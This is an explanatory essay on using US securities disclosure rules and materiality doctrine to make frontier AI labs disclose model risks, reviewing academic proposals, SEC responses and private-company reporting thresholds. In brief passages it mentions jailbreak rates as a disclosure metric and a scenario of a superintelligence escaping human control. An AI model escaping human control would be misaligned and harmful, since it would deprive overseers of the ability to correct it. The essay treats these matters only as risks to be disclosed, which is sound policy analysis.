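# Securities disclosure law as a tool for AI safety governance

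## How US securities law makes companies disclose risk

United States federal securities disclosure law requires companies that raise money from the public to publish information about their business, finances and risks. Congress set up the system in the 1930s to protect investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes and enforces the rules. Some legal scholars and policy researchers now also want to use the system to make the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence public.

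Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things that outsiders do not, such as how a model behaved in tests before release, how often its safeguards failed, and what their staff warned about. The law rarely obliges them to tell the public. As Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?*, even under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to market surveillance authorities and not to the public, which leaves US securities filings among the few public records of AI risk. Companies must file regularly and can face liability for material misstatements. If the law already forces some companies to reveal what they know, perhaps it could force AI developers to do the same. This may not work well, because the rules exist for people who buy shares, and most of the people an AI accident could hurt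 own no shares in the company responsible.

### Public money in exchange for public information

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register securities (shares, bonds and similar claims) before selling them to the public. The company must describe its business, property and management and the security on offer, and file financial statements certified by independent accountants. The SEC says this information lets investors, not the government, judge whether a security is worth buying. The agency requires the information to be accurate but does not guarantee that it is. Investors who lose money can recover some of it if they prove that the disclosure was incomplete or inaccurate. These rules do not stop a company from doing dangerous things, so a lab could lawfully sell its shares after disclosing that its product is hazardous.

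In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress created the SEC and extended disclosure requirements beyond the first sale of a security. Companies with publicly traded securities must keep reporting for as long as the public holds them.

A company that sells its shares only to a limited number of people or institutions, in a private offering, does not have to register the sale. Frontier labs grew up under this exemption. Joyce Jia observes in *The LLM Public Offering* that they paid for their expansion almost entirely with venture capital and private placements, and so never owed the public the disclosures that registration brings. (A private company can still acquire reporting duties if enough people come to hold its shares.)

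### The forms and their deadlines

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file Form S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus. The filing becomes public shortly afterward. Jia explains that an S-1 must include everything the form lists, plus any other material information needed to keep the listed items from misleading readers. For a frontier lab, she expected it to reveal the accumulated losses, the terms of contracts with cloud and chip suppliers that are also investors, and liabilities over training data. Those disclosures are mostly economic, but she also expected, much more ambitiously, that the first such filing would give a legally enforceable account of the risks that the lab's systems pose.

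Once public, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K, which repeats and updates much of the registration statement. SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) notes that the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the financial and certain other information in it. The SEC staff's reporting manual, which the accounting firm PwC reproduces, gives the largest companies 60 days after the end of the financial year to file and the next tier 75. Most newly public companies have 90, according to the podcast *The Reporting Calendar*. Companies also update their risks in shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, due within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. The SEC (2026) has proposed letting companies replace the quarterly reports with a semiannual one, which would double the time between scheduled updates. Knowledge at Wharton's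 *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published in late November, still treats the change as a proposal and argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

Companies report urgent news on Form 8-K, which they must often file within four business days of a specified event. The SEC's examples include signing or ending a major contract, completing an acquisition, changing auditors and replacing a director. The form has no item for an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules and relies on the general concept of materiality instead. A company whose model injures someone therefore has to file promptly only if one of the form's specified events also occurs.

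### Risk factors and the meaning of "material"

Regulation S-K is the SEC's rulebook for the non-financial content of these forms, and two of its items are the most relevant to disclosing dangers. Item 105 requires a "Risk Factors" section discussing the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky. Under the text in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, the company must explain concisely how each risk affects the company itself or the securities on offer. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company and requires any that are listed to go at the end of the section under their own heading. A company would therefore need to do more than warn that AI could harm society; it could meet the requirement by explaining that a harmful act by its own model could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

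The SEC revised this rule in 2020, hoping to make the sections shorter, but 79 percent of companies used more pages afterwards, according to *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool* by the law professor George Georgiev. He thinks boilerplate is a more serious problem than length.

US disclosure rules depend on the word "material", which two Supreme Court decisions define. The basic test comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its ten-member board, which then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over the document that the two companies sent to shareholders before they voted on the sale. Among other things, the document omitted that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that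 a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

The justices thought this bar too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court adopted a stricter test, under which an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important in deciding how to vote, or, put another way, that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Because materiality depends on what a reasonable person would infer from particular circumstances, the Court left most such disputes for trial. It sent Northway's case back without finding any of the omissions material as a matter of law.

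Most of the dangers of AI are things that might happen, and the more important case for those is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). In 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been discussing one with Combustion Engineering since 1976. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the deal became public sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of a contingent or speculative event depends on weighing its "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything the company does.

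The Court gave no formula, but a rough calculation with invented figures shows the effect. For a company worth $100 billion, a 50 percent chance of a $20 million fine is an expected loss of $10 million. A 1 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company is an expected loss of $1 billion, a hundred times as much. On this reasoning, the unlikely accident may well be the risk investors most need to hear about. But the calculation counts only what the company would lose, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however many other people the accident hurts.

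Companies judge materiality relative to their own size, so the largest can lawfully omit matters that are significant in absolute terms. Georgiev calls this problem "too big to disclose". An AI failure that would be a major part of a start-up's risk factors may be immaterial to a much larger technology company that develops the same kind of model.

### Known trends, and why remote catastrophes can drop out

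Item 303 governs management's discussion and analysis. Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* describes this part of a filing as a way for investors to see the company from management's perspective. In it, executives must cover known trends, events and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on the company's future.

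The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) explains how management decides which known events to disclose. If an event is likely to occur and reasonably likely to have a material effect, the company must disclose it. If the event is not likely but not remote either, or if management cannot assess its likelihood, management must assume that it will occur and consider the consequences. The company should disclose the event if those consequences would probably be material and a reasonable investor would think that omitting it significantly altered the mix of information. The company does not have to disclose remote events.

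One commenter urged the SEC to use the test from *Basic* here. The agency declined because that test could bring in matters "large in potential magnitude but low in probability". It also reasoned that *Basic* involved a merger, where people can readily estimate the odds, the timing and the effects.

Many people would describe an AI catastrophe in terms close to "large in potential magnitude but low in probability." Executives who reasonably consider a catastrophe remote can leave it out of this part of the filing, however large it would be. If they say they cannot estimate its likelihood, the SEC treats it the same way as an uncertainty that is not remote. The assessment must also be objectively reasonable, so a chief executive who has told interviewers that disaster is a serious possibility would have trouble calling it remote in a filing. The text of Item 105 has no "reasonably likely"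 threshold, so improbable disasters fit more naturally there.

### Three legal tools that reach different companies

People who discuss applying securities law to AI companies often don't distinguish between duties to disclose, bans on misleading statements, and protection for those who report to the SEC.

Duties to disclose have the narrowest reach. They apply to companies that register a public offering and to reporting companies, which must file regular reports with the SEC whether or not their shares trade on an exchange. A private lab below the registration thresholds does not have to file an S-1, 10-K or 8-K, whatever it has discovered about its models. A fact's importance alone does not create a duty to disclose it. In *Basic*, the Court stressed that it was ruling on whether the company's statements were accurate and complete, and that whether and when a company must disclose information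 is a separate question.

The antifraud rules, which ban misleading statements, also apply to private companies. SEC Rule 10b-5 forbids any untrue statement of a material fact, and any omission that makes a statement misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares a private lab sells to a venture fund. If the lab falsely tells the fund that a model passed its safety tests, and the tests matter to the investment, the lab could be liable much as a listed company would be. However, a lab that discloses little makes few statements that could be misleading, and investors in a private lab would find it harder to win a lawsuit. Under *Basic*, courts can presume that people who traded in a well-developed public market relied on the market price, and so on any public falsehood reflected in it. Private shares have no such market, so their buyers would ordinarily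 have to prove that they relied on the misleading statement itself.

Whistleblower protection also extends to private companies, because Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC. The information goes to the SEC, though, and the public may never see it.

### Material to whom?

The American standard is financial materiality, under which a company has to disclose a risk only if it matters to investors. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, defenders of this standard argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue.

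Impact materiality also covers harms that a company may do to other people, even if they never cost the company anything. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a case from November 2024, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The changes threatened the outlets' income and therefore press freedom, but the annual reports of Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no risk of this type before or after the changes.

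Double materiality applies the two standards together. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards use it, so Georgiev warns that an American company reporting in both the US and the EU may use "material" in two different senses. Even the European standards do not include AI as one of their ten topics.

The SEC is moving towards requiring less disclosure. It began a comprehensive review of its disclosure requirements in January 2026. Georgiev reports that in May it proposed to apply its full set of rules to fewer public companies and to rescind the climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years before.

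### What the evidence could establish

Disclosure can make AI safer only if it changes what labs do. Georgiev describes how disclosure can change companies' behavior. Insiders may avoid conduct they would have to disclose. Preparing a filing puts information in front of managers and directors, and brings in lawyers, auditors and underwriters who have their own reasons to check it. Shareholders can then vote, sell or sue. Georgiev is writing about corporate governance in general, and showing that disclosure has the same effects on the safety of AI models requires further evidence.

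Legal argument can establish how far the existing rules extend and what the SEC could add to them, but not whether officials will act. Enforcement and court cases are a better guide to that. The best-known AI example is a 2024 whistleblower complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements, though its claims are allegations rather than findings.

Some studies examine what companies write in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues, for instance, compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Such studies can show which harms companies warned about beforehand, but a company that gave no warning may have hidden the risk, judged it immaterial or failed to foresee it. Evidence about whether disclosure rules change companies' conduct has to come mainly from natural experiments, in which researchers compare companies that a past rule covered with companies it did not. One such rule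 required American mine operators to start publishing their safety records in financial filings. Applying the mining result to frontier AI requires further argument, because mine injuries can be counted every year, while there is no such data for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus comes closest to a direct test of the disclosure rules, because it is a frontier lab's description of its own risks to investors under threat of liability. But it is only one document, from a company that already talked often about AI danger, and a more reticent lab might write a very different one under the same rules.

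## Proposals for what companies should disclose about AI

None of the SEC's forms has a section for artificial intelligence, so a company must decide whether a fact about its models belongs under risk factors, under known trends or nowhere. Several scholars and policy researchers want more specific requirements, but they disagree about whether companies should describe the harm their AI does to people, the effects of AI on their business, or the properties of their models. The choice matters for safety because people can use a dangerous model for some time before it costs its developer any money.

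### Disclosure for the people whom algorithms affect

The legal scholar Sylvia Lu (2021), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure*, proposed using securities law to make companies' secret algorithms more transparent. Companies in finance, medicine and transport use machine learning to make decisions about people. Outsiders would struggle to understand these systems even if they could see them, and trade secret law lets companies hide them, so people may get no warning before a system harms them. Lu blames a gap in US disclosure rules, which in her view neglect what stakeholders need to know. Stakeholders include a company's shareholders, its users and others affected by its conduct.

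Lu would fill the gap by adding AI to the SEC's existing disclosure framework. Companies would report on their machine-learning systems in terms readers can understand, and would take account of stakeholders' interests and sustainability. She would limit the duty to "minimum necessary disclosure" so companies could keep most of their trade secrets. Because the proposal relies on the SEC's framework, the duty would most naturally fall on companies in any industry that already report to the SEC, not on AI developers in particular.

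The SEC has some authority to require AI disclosures. Congress let it require disclosures that are "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest or for the protection of investors, and *Human Capital Management Disclosures* (2025) defends a broad reading of that power for rules about companies' workforces. A similar reading would let the SEC require AI disclosures that serve the public as well as shareholders, but the SEC has not adopted that reading for AI.

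Lu's 2022 article, *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity*, gave a much more specific list, but based it on the European Union's directive on non-financial reporting instead of on American law. She would place the duty on large firms that develop AI-based products, since they can best afford it. These firms would periodically tell the public which AI techniques they use, whether their systems make biased or erroneous decisions, and how past AI incidents affected consumers, citizens, and the firm itself. They would also publish figures such as the share of revenue that comes from AI and the time they take to respond to reported privacy incidents. They would give source code and databases only to a government authority, and only when it needed them for an investigation.

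Google's 2021 report under the directive illustrates her complaint, because it did not list any data privacy risk among the company's principal risks. Lu's list applies double materiality, so it would make that omission much harder and would require a larger change to American practice than any of the later proposals.

### Copying the cybersecurity rules

The most detailed American proposal comes from the AI Disclosures Project, which the technologist Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss lead at the Social Science Research Council. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) accept financial materiality as the standard for disclosure. They address their case partly to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who has said that disclosure should follow that standard. They argue that if companies should tell investors what matters to the business, they should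 tell them about AI, because it is now among the biggest businesses there is.

Their design follows the SEC's treatment of hacking. In 2011 the SEC published nonbinding guidance on what companies should say about cybersecurity under existing headings, including risk factors and management's discussion and analysis. Binding rules followed in 2023. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That decision can come some time after the company discovers the intrusion, but the company may not delay it unreasonably. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage material cyber risks, how the board and management oversee those risks, and whether the risks have materially affected the business. Strauss and colleagues believe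 that these rules, backed by enforcement, have worked.

For AI, they would again start with guidance. The SEC would explain in plain English what counts as a material AI incident. Its examples would include systemic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate many customers, loss of access to another company's model, and "impactful changes to safety guardrails". (Guardrails are the training, filters and policies that keep a model from producing harmful output.) The SEC would also show companies where to discuss AI in the existing disclosure items on business, risk factors and known trends.

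The guidance would include warning signs that should prompt a company to consider filing an 8-K. Some are numerical, such as a statistically significant departure from the usual rate of harmful outputs or of successful "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Others are company decisions, such as changing guardrails in a way the company expects to affect harmful outputs, adding sensitive data to a training set, or moving core functions to another company's model. The company's lawyers would then judge whether the event was material and which 8-K item applied.

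Strauss and colleagues also propose adding an AI-incident item to Form 8-K. They define an incident as a development that arises from the use of AI and has "a meaningful effect on the business". A model that misprices loans would qualify, as would an outage that interrupts a service, but any change or failure would have to meaningfully affect operations, customers, compliance or financial results. They find that companies currently use 8-Ks mostly to announce commercial news about AI and rarely mention safety.

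In a new section of the 10-K, companies would describe how they manage AI from year to year, including where AI fits in their strategy, which managers and directors are accountable for it, how they test and monitor their systems and release changes, and how much they depend on outside models, data sources or a single cloud provider. They would mark the main facts with machine-readable tags, as they already do for cybersecurity, so that analysts and watchdogs could compare hundreds of filings by computer. Strauss and colleagues also want the SEC to keep prosecuting fraud and "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI, and want the registration rules changed so that large private labs have to report.

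### A weakened guardrail

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording of the 8-K item matters. A listed AI lab finds that its chatbot refuses too many harmless requests, so it loosens the filter that blocks dangerous ones. Two weeks later, the share of answers that the lab's monitoring classes as harmful has risen from 2 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. At 50 million answers a day, that is an increase from 10,000 harmful answers a day to 40,000.

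Under the proposed guidance, the lab should have told its lawyers before changing the filter, because it expected the change to affect harmful outputs. It should tell them again when the measured rate of those outputs rises. But Strauss and colleagues write that such signs inform the judgment of materiality without settling it, so the lab does not yet have to tell the public anything.

If a bank that provides a tenth of the lab's revenue suspended its contract because of the harmful answers, the lab would have to file an 8-K. It would probably also have to file if it took the product offline for a week, or if a regulator opened an investigation that could end in a very large fine.

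Suppose instead that scammers use the looser model to write more convincing messages. Their victims never learn which model wrote the messages, ordinary users like the change, and revenue goes up. Harmful outputs have quadrupled in this case too, but the lab has suffered no damage it would have to report.

Georgiev's "too big to disclose" problem also arises here. If the change leads to $50 million in refunds, that is 5 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion but about 0.01 percent for one that takes in $400 billion.

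The proposal leaves unclear what counts as an "impactful" change to guardrails. Strauss and colleagues list such changes among the material incidents that the guidance should define, but they also say that only an effect on the business should trigger the 8-K item. If "impactful" means that the model became more dangerous, the lab would report in the first weeks, possibly before anyone was hurt. If it means that the business suffered, the phrase adds nothing to the trigger. The SEC would have to choose between these readings when it wrote the rule, and the first would be far more useful for safety.

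The item also covers only effects that have already occurred. A lab whose own tests showed that the looser model gave usable instructions for a weapon would have found a risk but not yet an effect, so it could wait to disclose the matter in the risk factors of its next quarterly report, or of its next half-yearly report if the SEC adopts its pending proposal. Strauss and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and wrote that if quarterly reporting ends, companies should disclose more as events happen and in their annual reports.

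They do not intend the system to cover every danger. In a shorter article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast two accounts of AI risk. In one, a superintelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the other, companies competing for profit and market share release products too early and hide the problems. They argue that only the second belongs in corporate filings.

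Strauss and O'Reilly's disclosure proposal is the best developed, but it leaves out loss of control, the danger that matters to the people most worried about advanced AI. Strauss and O'Reilly have good reason to keep filings close to things that investors can check. However, the test in *Basic* has no exception for risks that sound far-fetched, so a lab that believed it might lose control of a model could have to say so in its risk factors.

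### How a filing is supposed to change conduct

Publishing a fact makes a model safer only if someone reacts to it and the company cares about the reaction. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes several groups that might react. Insurers set premiums, auditors check companies' claims, large buyers impose standards on their suppliers, and investors examine companies before putting money into them. All of them need reliable information about AI systems, so Tomei and colleagues want developers to publish it in a standard form. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

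The proposed disclosures cover AI models and how companies build them. Each quarter, a developer might publish how much it spends on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for running its models. It would also report how often it tests the models against deliberate attack, on what scale and with what results. The lab in the example would then have to publish worse test results even if no customer had left. Such measurements could reveal a danger earlier than a report on business effects would.

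These disclosures would work only if companies used comparable tests. Otherwise, a lab that tested against easy attacks could look safer than a more careful rival. Tomei and colleagues also do not draft a legal duty, but they suggest in an appendix where AI could fit in existing SEC filings. For instance, model failures and the difficulty of interpreting models would go under risk factors, and the effect of AI on performance would go under management's discussion.

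Companies can object that such reports help competitors and cost money. Tomei and colleagues answer the first objection with the example of drug companies, which publish trial methods and development timelines while patents protect their products. AI developers could likewise describe their processes without revealing their algorithms. Lu's principle of minimum necessary disclosure has the same aim. Tomei and colleagues also cite research in which a 200 percent rise in compliance costs could cut a start-up's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, so they would ask less of small companies.

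The most familiar route from disclosure to conduct runs through the share price and the cost of capital. Investors who learn of a risk pay less for the shares or demand a higher return, which gives managers a financial reason to reduce it. Tomei and colleagues put the investor's side of this in a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects. σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is what the investment is worth to the investor after adjusting for that dislike.

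An example with invented numbers shows why, under the formula, disclosure could help. Investors expect a return of 100 from a lab, believe that σ is 40 and have a λ of 0.5, so they value the lab at 80. In fact, its safeguards are poor and σ is 80. Better safeguards would cost 10 and lower σ to 40. If investors cannot see the safeguards, this spending lowers their valuation of the lab from 80 to 70. If they can see them, it raises their valuation from 60 to 70.

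The result holds only if poor safeguards put investors' own money at risk. Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. If an accident would hurt only strangers and the lab would never have to pay, σ stays at 40, and the lab is worth more if it doesn't spend money on better safeguards, even when everyone knows how poor the existing ones are.

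Better information could also lead investors to take more risk. Tomei and colleagues allow λ to rise or fall with the gap between what the company knows and what investors know. Poorly informed investors may be too bold, in which case disclosure would make them more careful, or too timid, in which case it would bring more money into risky projects. Tomei and colleagues think that investors take too much risk during periods of AI hype, which would mean that disclosure restrains them for now.

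Board oversight and internal controls can affect conduct before investors learn anything. Under the proposal from Strauss and colleagues, the lab in the example would have to track its rate of harmful answers and send the figures to its lawyers, even if it never filed an 8-K. Its annual report would name who is responsible for AI, which would give directors who had never asked about guardrails a reason to ask. A company could also respond by measuring less, because an unrecorded rise in harmful answers would trigger no warning. Having to describe its monitoring every year would make such a cutback harder to hide.

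Specific disclosures would also help shareholders who sue, because a court can more easily test a statement about who approves changes to a model than a warning that AI "may" cause harm. Strauss and colleagues cite a rise in US class actions over allegedly misleading statements about AI, from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with another 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote. They take the rise as a sign that investors are dissatisfied with current disclosure, but it could also be because more companies now promote themselves as AI businesses.

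Tomei and colleagues give historical examples of pressure from insurers, auditors and investors, but the examples vary in quality. After insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements. The higher price clearly changed behavior, but insurers have long records of storm damage and nothing similar for advanced AI. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that insurers struggle to assess opaque models, and that many businesses depend on the same few models, so one failure could spread across industries.

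They also describe how the videoconferencing company Zoom hired outside security firms and then strengthened its encryption after scrutiny of its weaknesses. Their account of BP is less convincing. They credit investors with improving the company's safety governance, but the investors acted after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion. They also count BP's later plan to spend $5 billion a year on cleaner energy as a success, but that plan has little to do with the safety of drilling.

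Public filings of test results add most for journalists, researchers and members of the public, who cannot obtain the results privately through a contract, as insurers and large customers often can. Strauss and O'Reilly list journalism, auditing, banking and securities law among the institutions that disclosure supports.

The proposals would treat the weakened guardrail differently, and each needs different people to act on the information.

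| Proposal | Would the weakened guardrail appear in a filing? | Channels it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | Probably, if it harmed users or other stakeholders | Scrutiny by users, regulators and the public |
| Strauss and colleagues | In an 8-K, only if it had a meaningful effect on the business | Cost of capital, board oversight and internal controls, lawsuits and SEC enforcement |
| Tomei and colleagues | Yes, through worse results in regular tests | Insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors |

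### The SEC's response

In November 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee posted a more modest draft proposal on AI disclosure. Congress created the committee in the Dodd-Frank Act to advise the agency, which can ignore its recommendations. The draft drew partly on a 2024 study by Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025).

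On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted, with some dissent, to recommend that the SEC issue guidance on AI disclosure. The members had found a "lack of consistency" in what companies tell investors about AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wanted each company to define what it means by AI, disclose how its board oversees the technology, and report on material uses of AI in its own operations and in consumer products.

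According to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), the draft would have the SEC fit the guidance into existing parts of Regulation S-K, including those on the company's business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and known trends. The committee did not ask for a new form or 8-K item. The legal blog freewritings.law still found the recommendations fairly prescriptive and similar in spirit to the cybersecurity rules. The recommendations rely on investors comparing companies and on boards paying attention, and they would not require the lab in the example to report its guardrail promptly.

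The commissioners disagreed about the recommendation. Crenshaw called it "very helpful" in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). Atkins rejected it the same day, saying that the SEC's rules already require companies to report such information if it is material (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025). He said investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies (Nelson Mullins, *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*).

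Former SEC commissioner Lee (2021) had disputed this reasoning four years earlier, in the debate over climate disclosure. In *SEC Commissioner Lee Speaks on Myths and Misconceptions About Materiality*, she called it a myth that companies already have to disclose everything material to investors. *Basic* supports her on the law, since a company has no duty to disclose a fact just because it is material.

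Atkins is partly right about AI. Under Items 105 and 303, a reporting company that knows of a serious AI risk will usually have to disclose it eventually. But neither item requires the company to report an AI incident within days or to say who on the board is responsible for the technology. Strauss and colleagues wanted to fill the first gap, and the committee wanted to fill the second.

People also disagree about whether companies can judge materiality for themselves. In a comment letter to the SEC, a group calling itself The Alliance argues that companies disclose too little when they make this judgment, because they have every incentive to find bad news immaterial. Its example is the SEC's 2020 rule on workforce disclosure, which left the details to companies. The Investor Advisory Committee later recommended more specific criteria because investors still could not compare what companies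 disclosed.

Atkins gave his fullest answer on March 4, 2026, at a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* quotes him as saying that "prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology." He argued that adding line items for each new technology could produce so much information that it would hide more than it revealed. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *TSC*. This worry applies more strongly to the long lists in Lu's 2022 article than to an 8-K item that covers only events with a meaningful effect on the business.

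The SEC set up an AI Task Force in August 2025, but Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) describes its job as developing AI tools for the agency's own use. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the SEC was still relying on materiality in November 2026. Enforcement is therefore the only part of the program from Strauss and colleagues that fits the agency's present policy. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief has said staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

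In November 2026 the SEC (2026) also proposed changes to what companies disclose about executives' and directors' pay. Its September proposal to rescind the shareholder proposal rule (SEC, 2026) could matter more for AI. That rule lets qualifying shareholders put a resolution on the company's ballot at the company's expense. If it were rescinded, investors who learned from a filing that a lab had weakened its safeguards could still sell their shares or vote against directors, but they would lose a cheap way to ask other shareholders to demand a change.

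## Proposals to make private AI companies report

The disclosure duties that Strauss and colleagues want would apply only to companies that file with the SEC, and a lab can become very large before it has to file. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it published its registration statement in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors had already valued it at $965 billion in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), when the public could not read any of its filings.

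### Raising billions in private

According to *Unicorniphobia* (Platt, 2023), a company can become a reporting company in three ways: by listing its shares on a national exchange, selling securities in a public offering, or passing a statutory limit on its size and number of shareholders. A lab can avoid the first two for as long as private investors will fund it.

Regulation D, a set of SEC exemptions for private offerings, lets a private company raise unlimited amounts of money. Strauss and colleagues describe the two main routes. Under Rule 506(b), a company may sell to any number of accredited investors, meaning institutions and people with a high income or net worth, and to up to 35 other financially sophisticated buyers, provided it does not advertise. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but the company must verify that every buyer is accredited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised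 more than $50 billion of venture capital in 2025.

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a company to report once enough people hold its shares. It originally applied to companies with 500 shareholders and more than $1 million in assets, according to *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* (Moini, 2026). Strauss and colleagues credit the original limit with pushing Google and Facebook to go public.

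Congress loosened the registration rule in the JOBS Act of 2012, which was meant to let growing companies stay private longer. A company with more than $10 million in assets now must register when it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. A holder of record is a person or entity whose name is on the company's own list of shareholders.

Whether a company must report depends on who counts as a holder as well as on the number of holders. The JOBS Act excludes from the count employees who received their shares as pay. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a shell company that pools money from many people to buy shares in one business, counts as a single holder. SEC Rule 12g5-1 makes an exception if the company knows or has reason to know that people are using an SPV mainly to get around Section 12(g), but that purpose may be hard to prove.

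### A lab with 15,320 owners

A hypothetical lab has sold shares directly to 300 accredited investors and 20 unaccredited advisers, and has paid 5,000 employees partly in shares. Another 10,000 accredited investors own a stake through 40 SPVs, with 250 in each. Altogether, 15,320 people and institutions gain or lose money as the lab's value changes.

| Counting rule | Holders counted | Does the lab have to report? |
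|---|---|---|
| Present law (2,000 holders) | 360 | No |
| Present law with the old limit of 500 | 360 | No |
| Employees also count | 5,360 | Yes |
| Investors in SPVs count individually | 10,320 | Yes |

Current law counts only the 320 direct buyers and the 40 SPVs. Reversing the JOBS Act's fourfold increase in the threshold, which the act's critics often point to, would not change whether this lab has to report. The lab would have to report if the law counted either the employees or the people behind the SPVs.

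### Counting owners or measuring the company

Strauss and colleagues would change both counting rules, "looking through" each SPV to count the investors behind it and excluding fewer employees. They would also cap fundraising under Regulation D, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime or at 250 shareholders, and require companies that reach the cap to report. Anthropic would have reached the $1 billion limit after raising less than 1 percent of its $141 billion. A cap that low would also require many companies that have nothing to do with AI to report.

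Proponents of mandatory reporting argue that a company drawing on the public's savings at scale should meet public disclosure standards. They add that private labs already affect people who own only listed shares. The share prices of Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD rose sharply after OpenAI announced partnerships with them, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Shareholders in those companies therefore carry some of the labs' risks but cannot read the labs' accounts.

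The law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues against SPVs in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026). She argues that hiding thousands of owners behind a few holders of record became a defining feature of private markets, and that it gave companies much of what a stock market offers, including trading and worldwide demand for their shares, without the legal duties. Her evidence includes two notices from May 11, 2026. OpenAI warned that unauthorized transfers of its shares through SPVs, digital tokens and forward contracts (agreements to deliver shares later) might be invalid. Anthropic declared that transactions its board had not approved were void.

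Alon-Beck reads the notices as close to an admission that the boom in private AI shares rested on weak legal foundations, and as a cleanup before the companies went public. The timing is consistent with this reading, since both submitted draft registration statements within a month. But the notices concerned transfers that the companies had not authorized, and objecting to such transfers is not an admission of using SPVs to avoid reporting. The notices also do not establish how many owners either company would have had under look-through counting. Before look-through counting could work, Congress or the SEC would have to decide whether a buyer whose stake is void should count as an owner. Meanwhile, some people who thought they had bought a stake in a lab may have no enforceable rights.

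Moini would stop relying on the number of holders. A company with 200 institutional investors, a $500 billion valuation and a million business customers can stay below the holder limit even if nobody invests through an SPV. Moini would therefore add triggers based on the company itself, and mentions valuation, capital raised, revenue and number of employees as options that academics and SEC commissioners have considered. The company would file the existing 10-K and 10-Q but would not have to list its shares.

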